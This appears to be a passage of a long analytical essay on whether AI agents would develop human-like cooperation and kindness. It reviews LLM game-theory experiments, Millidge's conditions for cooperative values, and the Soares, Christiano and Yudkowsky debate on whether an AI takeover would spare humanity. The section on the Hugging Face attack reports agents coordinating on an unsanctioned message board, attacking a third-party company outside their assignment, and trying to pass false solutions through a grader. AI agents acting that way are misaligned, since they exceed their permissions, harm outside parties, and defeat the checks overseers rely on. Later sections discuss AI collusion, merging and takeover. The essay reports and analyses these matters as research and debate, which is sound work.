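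Running the simulation 500 times removes most of the luck in the selection process, but the results are still less precise than they look, because every run uses the same 25 strategies per attitude and a model might write rather different ones next time. Each model also coded its own strategies, so poor programming can be mistaken for poor strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the cooperative leaning persists because developers train models in ways that penalise something like defection, but concedes that similar training data could also explain it. Neither explanation involves the models learning to cooperate from one another.

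### Larger groups and shared resources

Players in a large group often cannot direct retaliation at whoever defected, as they can in a two-player game. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested larger groups with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model again wrote strategies, half under prompts to be selfish and half under prompts to serve the group, and turned them into code. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not who.

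One of the three games is about a shared resource, such as a forest. Each of $n$ players takes either a modest share or twice as much. If everyone is modest, the group removes half the stock and it grows back completely. If everyone takes double, nothing is left to regrow. In general, when a share $f$ of the players hold back, a stock $S$ shrinks to

$$S'=\frac{f}{2}\,S$$

and then grows to $S'+2S'(1-S'/k)$, where $k$ is the largest stock the land can support. Growth can at most triple what is left, so the new stock is always below $\tfrac{3f}{2}S$, and a forest in which no more than two-thirds of the players ever hold back will dwindle. If half of them do, a full stock of 100 falls to 62.5, then 42, then 29.

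Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After each set of games, a user compares results with a random other user and is more likely to copy that user's choice if it earned more. This repeats for 2,000 generations. The table shows how many users ended up with a group-minded assistant, and how well everyone did on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

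| Game | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: group-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

In the third game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and nobody does otherwise.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance clustering, a form of assortment. If half of all users are group-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of them, and such groups do so well that others copy them. A random group of 64 will almost never be entirely group-minded. In the public goods game, contributors also get less back in larger groups. The game doubles each unit contributed and divides it equally among the members, so a contributor gets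 back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Aiming for the group's benefit did not always produce the best outcome either. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's group-minded strategies reached just half of the possible welfare. In the disaster game, group-minded strategies tended to contribute more than necessary.

These results fit the earlier finding that people who copy whoever earns most tend to become less cooperative. They also count against the idea that inherited cooperation can survive competition unaided. But the simulated agents couldn't talk, build reputations or punish specific agents, as human communities that manage a forest well usually can. Their users also cared only about earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

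### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Two studies from 2025 suggest that early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were less cooperative than models that answer directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of a model into a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members couldn't. The game multiplied the tokens that each group's members contributed by 1.6 and divided the total equally among them.

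If all seven players are in one group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. A player who contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything gets 47. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, human players contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
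| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o and o1 in six games of cooperation and punishment. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

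It is tempting to conclude that thinking dissolves inherited kindness, as Millidge's account of values as shortcuts might lead one to expect. The table doesn't support quite so simple a story. GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in much more than how long they think. The closest thing to a clean comparison is o3-mini at three levels of effort, and there the average contribution went *up* with more reasoning. (Free-riding was also most common at the highest level, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of that version, and only one of o1-preview.)

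The prompts gave no goal, so each model had to choose one. In one sample of its reasoning, o1-mini tried to maximize its own tokens and correctly concluded that it should contribute nothing. This may be a habit from training on problems with a single right answer, rather than a settled preference for itself over others. Llama's sample reasoning also focused on its own payoff, but concluded that contributing everything would increase it. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so that is true only if others respond with rewards or larger contributions. Some of the cooperation among the models that don't reason may therefore have come from miscalculation, as it seems to have done among the people who matched contributions from a computer. If so, better reasoning corrected a mistake, and the cooperation it removed was not evidence of concern for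 others.

Agents gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it collapsed. This is some evidence that the models were pursuing different goals, although another language model categorized the arguments, and the reasons a model writes before acting may not cause the action.

The models also used rewards much more than punishments, whereas people in the human experiment punished more than they rewarded. This may be because the models were trained to be helpful.

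### Moral characters in a simulated Stone Age

Most of the experiments so far score agents in points. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead have language models play hunter-gatherers who collect plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each agent slowly loses health points and dies when it runs out or reaches old age. The researchers assign each agent one of four dispositions, which its children inherit. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who care about others in return, and universal agents about everyone.

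Every run starts with two agents of each character and lasts 80 steps. Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which each character still had living members at the end:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Characters hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
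| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst overall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that judging others takes time and leads to mistakes. Universal agents avoid this because they help without first judging who deserves it. They survived in all four runs in which agents couldn't see each other's characters.

But the prompts contributed a lot to this result. The selfish prompt instructs an agent to have as many children as possible and spend no effort raising them. Children start with 3 of a possible 40 health points and usually need food from a parent to survive. Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness this way to distinguish it from caring about kin, but this seriously handicaps selfish lineages for reasons unrelated to how they treat strangers. When food was plentiful, the agents who cared only for their families survived most often.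 Neglect of children can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the two harsher settings with visible characters, the kin-focused agents died out in all eight runs and the selfish ones in six.

The prompts also create alliances by instructing reciprocal agents to help both their own type and universal agents, so half of the starting population is told to help one another. The selfish prompt tells agents to be willing to lie, steal and fight, and in some runs selfish agents attacked one another. A sensible selfish agent would raise its children, keep agreements as long as they benefited it, and avoid pointless fights. No agent of this kind took part, much as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations included no far-sighted selfish player.

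Zhou and colleagues say that individual agents follow their instructions and that the simulation leaves open only what happens to each population. Even that outcome may partly reflect the language model's training on human writing, which is full of villains who turn on each other and lose. Repeating the baseline with two other language models gave similar results, but those models were trained on much the same stories. The simulation is useful for suggesting mechanisms, such as the time it takes to judge others, but it is weak evidence that selfishness loses.

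### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

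Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they worked together toward goals that none could have reached alone. The agents were trying to get false solutions past an automated grader, and the attack was part of their effort to learn how.

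These agents cooperated on a large scale although nobody had arranged a game or assigned them a cooperative character. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, had no part in the tests and no dealings with the agents that could have given them a reason to treat it well. The Greek news site Newsbeast, in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, reports that many agents recognised in their messages that the attack lay outside their assignment, and that with few exceptions they took part anyway. So cooperating with other agents did not strengthen any inhibitions from their training enough to protect a third party. Human groups have often behaved in the same way, usually out of hostility, but the agents showed no sign of hostility and attacked the company because it had something they could use.

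Their motives towards each other are harder to judge. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One wrote that it should obey the collective, stalled for a while, and then tried an experiment that meant failing its own test. Such sacrifices aren't clear evidence of devotion, because paperclip maximizers that all wanted the same paperclips would also give themselves up whenever that led to more. Agents that shared the aim of beating the grader could likewise sacrifice themselves without caring about one another.

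Training could also explain why agents help each other. A model trained to be helpful may treat another agent's message as a request to carry out. A model trained on thousands of stories about comrades may write like a comrade when placed in a group. To distinguish these effects from real concern, investigators would need to test whether an agent helps another whose success does not advance the shared goal.

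The evidence is limited. There were too many messages to read by hand in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. Roughly 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but some may never have had the chance to join, so we can't assume they all refused. We also can't infer how often agents would do this in ordinary use from a single incident set off partly by impossible problems.

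The incident also does not settle where a readiness to cooperate comes from. The agents had finished most of their training before they found each other, and they cooperated within days. That is far too little time for selection among rivals to have shaped their goals, so they must have had most of their readiness to cooperate before they met.

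## Whether the conditions behind human kindness would hold for AI systems

Language models get their first cooperative habits from human writing and from training, but AI systems may then interact with one another for a very long time. Whether those interactions would make them kind, or keep them kind, depends partly on how closely their circumstances resemble those in which people became kind. Beren Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, a need to prevent defection, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computation. He thinks AI systems could fail to meet several of them.

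### The six conditions

Equal power matters because a coalition can restrain a strong member only if the others together are stronger. Millidge points out that an agent can be more powerful than any other agent and still be much less powerful than all the others combined. For example, if an AI has three times the power of each of its nine rivals, a coalition of all nine is still three times as strong as the AI.

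AI systems could lose this balance if a small lead feeds on itself. Millidge thinks that unlikely, because most returns in the real world diminish, and he expects returns to intelligence to do the same. Suppose an AI improves itself, so that its capability $I$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I^{a},$$

and a leader starts at 4 while its rival starts at 1. If $a$ is 1/2, the leader reaches 49 when the rival reaches 36, so a fourfold lead shrinks to less than one and a half. If $a$ is 1, the lead stays fourfold. If $a$ is 2, the rival has only reached 1.25 by the time the leader reaches 20, and the gap keeps widening. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $a$ for AI research, and the formula leaves out the possibility that a leader simply takes its rivals' chips.

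AI systems would probably gain from trading with each other. Even two AIs that want to use the same matter for quite different things both lose by fighting over it. Trade between AIs and people is less secure. An AI that can do all of a woman's work more cheaply than she can might still trade with her for her land, but it could also take the land if nobody can stop it.

Defection may need less policing among AI systems, because they might examine each other's code and thoughts and so catch a cheat in advance.

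AIs should remember each other's past conduct better than people do. Millidge gives the example of somebody who behaved badly 60 years ago and was forgiven because everyone forgot. But reputation also requires a lasting identity. If an AI loses 2 points by taking a new identity and gains 5 by cheating once, it can cheat, start again under a new name and gain 3 points overall. Others could respond as vampire bats do, by trusting newcomers with very little at first. A copy that its operator will delete tonight has no future of its own to protect, so its conduct depends on whether it cares what happens to other copies.

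AIs may communicate far better than people, by sending each other their internal states instead of putting them into words. Millidge thinks different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, which would make it easier to translate one network's states for another. Better communication would help AIs reach agreements, including agreements at the expense of people, who couldn't follow or join such fast exchanges.

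Computing power may not stay limited, and an AI with enough of it could do without moral rules of thumb. But its rivals would have more computing power too. Two equally capable agents can't each run a complete simulation of the other, because each simulation would have to contain the other. AIs may therefore still need rules of thumb for dealing with their equals. They would need them much less with people, because a far more capable system might predict people's reactions well enough to tell when cheating is safe.

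### Copying, merging and inspection

AI systems can do some things that people can't. Millidge asks why ancient Egypt didn't grow into a world empire, since conquered land pays for troops who can conquer more land. He answers that the pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want his throne and officials who kept some of the taxes. If revenue passes through five layers of officials and each keeps a tenth, only 59% reaches the top. An AI could instead send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them.

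Copies of an AI cooperate easily if they share a goal about the world. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness between exact copies is 1, so selection would favour any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Two copies of a paperclip maximizer have the same reason to help each other, because it doesn't matter to either of them which one makes the paperclips. But if each copy seeks *its own* reward, the copies are as much rivals as strangers would be. A commenter on Millidge's talk compared copying to a zombie horde, because an AI that gets more chips runs more copies, which go after more chips. Such copies could be completely loyal to each other and still show no mercy to anyone else.

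Millidge doubts that a mind indifferent to paperclips would merge with one that wants them. A commenter on Millidge's talk replied that a paperclip AI with 99% of the bargaining power and a staple AI with 1% could merge into one mind that cares about both in those proportions, and both could gain. Suppose they have 100 tonnes of metal, and a fight would destroy 10 tonnes and divide the rest in proportion to their power. The paperclip AI would end up with 89.1 tonnes and the staple AI with 0.9, whereas a merged mind could use 99 tonnes for paperclips and 1 for staples.

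The staple AI has to be careful about how they write the joint goal, though. Let $P$ and $S$ be the tonnes that go to paperclips and staples. If the merged mind maximizes $0.99P+0.01S$, it turns all the metal into paperclips, because each tonne of them counts 99 times as much. If it maximizes

$$0.99\ln P+0.01\ln S,$$

where each further tonne of anything counts for less, the best division is exactly 99 and 1. A small share of a goal is worth something only if the merged mind can't satisfy the goal better by ignoring that share.

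Another commenter thought merging was less strange than it sounds, since people partly adopt the goals of their friends and families, and build firms and institutions that combine many people's wishes. That is true, but people usually take on a friend's goals through affection, while two programs could adopt each other's goals by editing a file.

AI systems that can read each other's code could cooperate even if they are strangers who meet only once. Before a single prisoner's dilemma, a program could read the other player's code, then cooperate if it is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But one extra space in either copy would make both defect, so researchers have also designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that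 the other will cooperate with them. Two such programs can find the proofs and cooperate even when different people wrote them. As a commenter on Millidge's talk noted, Yudkowsky co-wrote a paper on cooperation between algorithms, so it is wrong to say that he only thought about a lone AI.

Real systems are much harder to check. Nobody fully understands the billions of numbers in a neural network, even when they can read all of them. An agent would also need to know that the network it inspected is the one the other side is running. If AIs solve these problems, they could reach agreements that human governments can't, because neither side would have to trust the other's promises.

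AI systems might cooperate more than people do while needing less of the trust and affection that make human cooperation attractive. People rely on trust when they can't check what a partner will do, and affection helps them decide whom to trust. An agent that can verify its partner's next move doesn't need to know whether that partner likes it.

AIs could also live for millions of years. Millidge expects such long horizons to strengthen cooperation, but patience has this effect only among parties that can keep punishing each other, as the earlier example of seizing a resource showed.

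### If many minds become one

Copying and merging might turn a world of many AIs back into a singleton. Millidge thinks that joining a large "super-mind" could become better for an AI than staying outside it, and that nothing would break up a singleton once it existed. If a singleton would be permanent, a 1% chance per century of one forming adds up to a 63% chance after 100 centuries and over 99% after 500.

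None of the pressures behind human cooperation act on a singleton, so how it treats people depends on the goals it starts with. Millidge is more hopeful if the singleton forms by agreement, because many members would then have to find its values acceptable. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs cooperate in societies that outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But members with little power would have little influence on the terms, and once the singleton formed, no outside rival would be left to enforce them.

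The singleton may be less permanent than Millidge assumes because, as he points out himself, a mind spread over several stars couldn't think as one. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, but more than four years to reach the nearest star. The mind would have to send out successors that act alone for long periods, and their values could drift until some started reproducing for themselves, which he calls "mind cancer". He also suggests that minds might merge temporarily and then separate, as the cells of slime moulds do.

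### Four reasons why kindness might not recur

In 2022, Soares listed four reasons to doubt that training among other agents would give an AI anything like human kindness. A similar list appears in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares starts from the premise that other things can serve the purpose kindness served for our ancestors. His examples are a record of honesty, a readable mind, and merging at once with potential allies. The supplement compares kindness to swimming, since a submarine can move through water well without swimming like a fish.

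The optimists' best reply is that most people aren't sociopaths. If a simple change to human psychology, such as removing concern for others, gave people many more children, it should have spread long ago. It hasn't, apparently because people can often detect those who don't really care and avoid dealing with them. This is good evidence that caring beat the alternatives available to ancestral humans. But it isn't evidence that caring would beat strategies they lacked and AI systems might have, such as publishing their source code or merging with one another.

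A commenter also objected that niceness isn't unnatural, since it appears often and reliably in nature. Bats, rats and marmosets do help one another, but they are all mammals, with similar brains and a long shared history of mothers feeding their young, so they are closer to one independent example than to three. Octopuses, which evolved separately, form no lasting bonds.

Soares also thinks many details of human kindness are accidental. An agent that builds trust by adopting some of its partner's goals still has to settle how many to adopt, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to watch for and when tolerance becomes friendship. Power corrupts people, but a different trigger might turn another kind of mind from a friend into an enemy, and people wouldn't know to guard against it. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, describes hypothetical aliens who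 were good at arithmetic before they began living in groups. They might track exactly who shares 50% of their genes and who shares 12.5%, and never develop a goodwill that can extend to anyone, related or not.

The supplement adds accidents of culture to these conditions. It argues that Christian belief in the equal standing of souls helped end slavery, and that we don't know whether people would have reached universal concern without such a belief. The role of religion in British abolition supports the first point. But slaveholders read the same Bible, so the belief can't have been enough on its own, and a single history can't show that it was necessary.

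The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from a list of such accidents. He understood Yudkowsky to be naming about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, including trading favours, using empathy to predict others and not being smart enough to keep exact accounts. Christiano argued that if each feature adds some kindness, other species will have their own such features, and a long list makes it less likely that humans are unusual in being kind.

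Much depends on how the features combine. Suppose there are ten, and another kind of mind has a 70% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. If kindness needs all ten, its chance is

$$0.7^{10}\approx 3\%.$$

If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, the chance is $1-0.3^{10}$, or more than 99.999%. Soares's examples fit the first calculation better for the question of whether a mind will have something like full human kindness. Christiano was asking only about a slight concern for others, and the second calculation may be more accurate for that. The 70% is invented, and it could be much lower for AI systems trained on puzzles and text.

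According to Soares, empathy may depend on how our brains work. When you see someone drop a rock on her toe, you wince. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that early humans needed to predict one another and, because their brains were much alike, could use their own as a template. They imagined being the other person, and some of the imagined pain leaked into their own feelings. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself and may predict their pain very accurately without feeling anything in response.

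Someone who had reviewed research on how values form during learning replied that if concern for others depends on using the same machinery for oneself and for others, designers could deliberately choose an architecture that does this. They also expected machine learning to tend toward this shortcut, since it is as efficient for a network as it was for evolution. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, which estimated others' rewards from their own, show that the method works in simple games but depends on the other agents being similar to them. Another commenter, who spends most of his time studying human social instincts, wanted to understand them well enough to adapt them. He warned against copying them exactly, because they might work only in something with a human body that grows up at human speed in a family.

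Both commenters agreed with Soares that it would be a bad plan to let AIs evolve among other AIs and hope that kindness emerges as it did in us, which matters for Millidge's argument. They place their hope in designers, who can aim at kindness directly, as evolution never did. This seems to me the best answer to the argument from accidental detail, since a designer doesn't have to repeat an accident to get its result. But it depends on what engineers can achieve rather than on what competition produces, and nobody has yet shown that engineers can reliably instil a lasting concern for others.

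Soares's last reason is that reflection could change an AI's kindness. An AI might notice that it is nice to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. It could resolve the conflict by extending its niceness to everyone or by getting rid of it. It might also notice that its abstract reasoning about game theory often recommends things that are not nice, decide that the theory is correct, and replace its kindness with more efficient tools. Reflection changes people too. Soares describes someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but eventually stops because of a slight doubt about it, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt.

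The reply is that an agent that already values others for their own sake, and approves of doing so, will try to avoid changes it expects to destroy that concern. A paperclip maximizer protects its goal for the same reason. This reply is strong for a mind whose kindness is already secure, but it doesn't help during the earlier period, when the AI has some kind impulses among many others and hasn't decided which to keep.

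### How little kindness would be enough

Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he disagreed with those who were nearly certain that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all. People care slightly about weaker creatures. They care a little whether cows get what cows want, not just whether cows look nice, and he thought humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak beings exist. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent mind, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would have a million times less of this concern.

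Earth receives only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that could capture the Sun's whole output would need to give up less than a billionth of it to leave Earth its daylight. A trillionth would be about a fifth of one per cent of Earth's sunlight, which is too little to keep the planet alive but about 20 times the power that human civilisation uses now. People might survive on that in some form, though not by living as they do today.

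So small a gift would barely affect an AI's ability to compete. If its lineage grows by one part in a billion less each period than it otherwise would, it is only 0.1% smaller after a million periods. Christiano therefore thought that selection can't determine whether such slight kindness survives. He was impressed by one counterargument, that evolution largely shaped people before they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable, so training has more time to remove kindness. He thought this argument worked only if being kind lowers an AI's score in training, and developers often reward the appearance of kindness.

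Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't spare Earth merely because it would give up little by doing so. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who has about \$170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of sunlight is \$77, and Arnault won't send you \$77. The comparison shows that wealth doesn't produce gifts by itself, but it is not quite fair to Christiano. Arnault can't say yes to everybody, because \$77 for each of eight billion people would be more than \$600 billion, whereas humanity would be the only one asking the AI, or one of very few. Christiano also never claimed that the small size of the sacrifice would motivate the AI, only that a slight concern would be enough when the sacrifice is small.

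An AI that leaves people alone may also give up more than the sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that living things store energy, and recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as that square metre gets from a day of sunshine. An early boost could let the AI's probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. If the boost saved ten days out of ten billion years of expansion, an AI that spared the biosphere would lose about three parts in a trillion of that time. Concern for people that made up a billionth of what the AI cared about would outweigh this loss, but a trillionth would not. If people were instead in the way of its factories for ten years, the AI would lose about a billionth of the time.

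The example of the cows is least reassuring here, because people spend something on the welfare of animals but far more on eating them. A mind with a slight concern for us would act on it only if that concern outweighed what it could gain by using us. Christiano accepts that people kill cows when doing so helps them get something else they want.

Soares replied that "caring about the weak" could mean too many things. An AI might grant people's wishes and let the most foolish ruin themselves. It might also prefer something close to helping us, as people who met a young alien species might rather teach it about friendship than give it what it asked for. Christiano answered that if someone hates how you are trying to help her, you normally try another way. People who wanted to be kind to a species that could talk wouldn't need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid murdering it. Another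 commenter added that a helper who is unsure can always leave the creatures alone.

I think Christiano has the stronger argument here, provided the AI responds to what people actually want. Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that it would keep doing so. He expects ideas such as "existing beings" and "their preferences" to change under long reflection, just as people who stopped believing in gods also stopped asking what the gods wanted. An AI's kindness might then come to favour beings that don't yet exist over those that do. Soares came to think it somewhat more plausible that a hostile AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit its tastes.

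Humanity could survive without keeping control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs care even slightly about human welfare, a likely outcome is that humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, with a tiny fraction of the resources it might have had and no way to get more.

### Whether machines would count people in

Many commenters on Millidge's talk accept that AI systems might cooperate and ask what people would gain from it. One could imagine a society of machines with trust, alliances, affection and play, but saw no reason to be confident that any of it would include people, or even machines able to enjoy it. Corporations keep agreements and protect their reputations, which is useful, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter thought people would die out in such a world, and that the interesting cooperation would take place among the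 machines afterwards.

To an outsider, a well-coordinated society of AIs might look much like a singleton. A commenter compared the outsider to a wild animal that wanders into a town. The residents may often quarrel among themselves, but they deal with the animal almost as a single creature would. The balance of power among them doesn't help the animal unless one of them is on its side.

Millidge hopes that many AIs would care about people. Different people will give AIs different values, but if those values overlap on a decent life for humans, the AIs' combined strength might protect us. Suppose 100 equally powerful AIs each put 5% of their concern into human welfare and 95% into a private project. If they pool their resources and divide them by the earlier formula for merging, human welfare gets 5% of the total and each project gets 0.95%. If only one of the 100 cares about people, human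 welfare gets 0.05%. If the total is the Sun's output, that is still about a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

If none of the AIs cares about people, people get nothing. The calculation also assumes that the AIs settle their differences by bargaining, that those that care about people have bargaining power, and that no one else wants people gone or can profit by pushing them aside. If these assumptions hold, the calculation supports Millidge's advice to make as many well-disposed AIs as possible. That advice relies on designers to build concern for people into many AIs, rather than on competition to produce it.

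His other suggestion, connecting human brains to the machines' society, would help people follow what happens there and perhaps take part. One commenter imagined people happily belonging to many overlapping groups of minds and benefiting from the groups' competence. But a faster connection doesn't give people anything to bargain with. If the machines can do everything people do, people's membership depends on the machines' goodwill, just as their survival did before.
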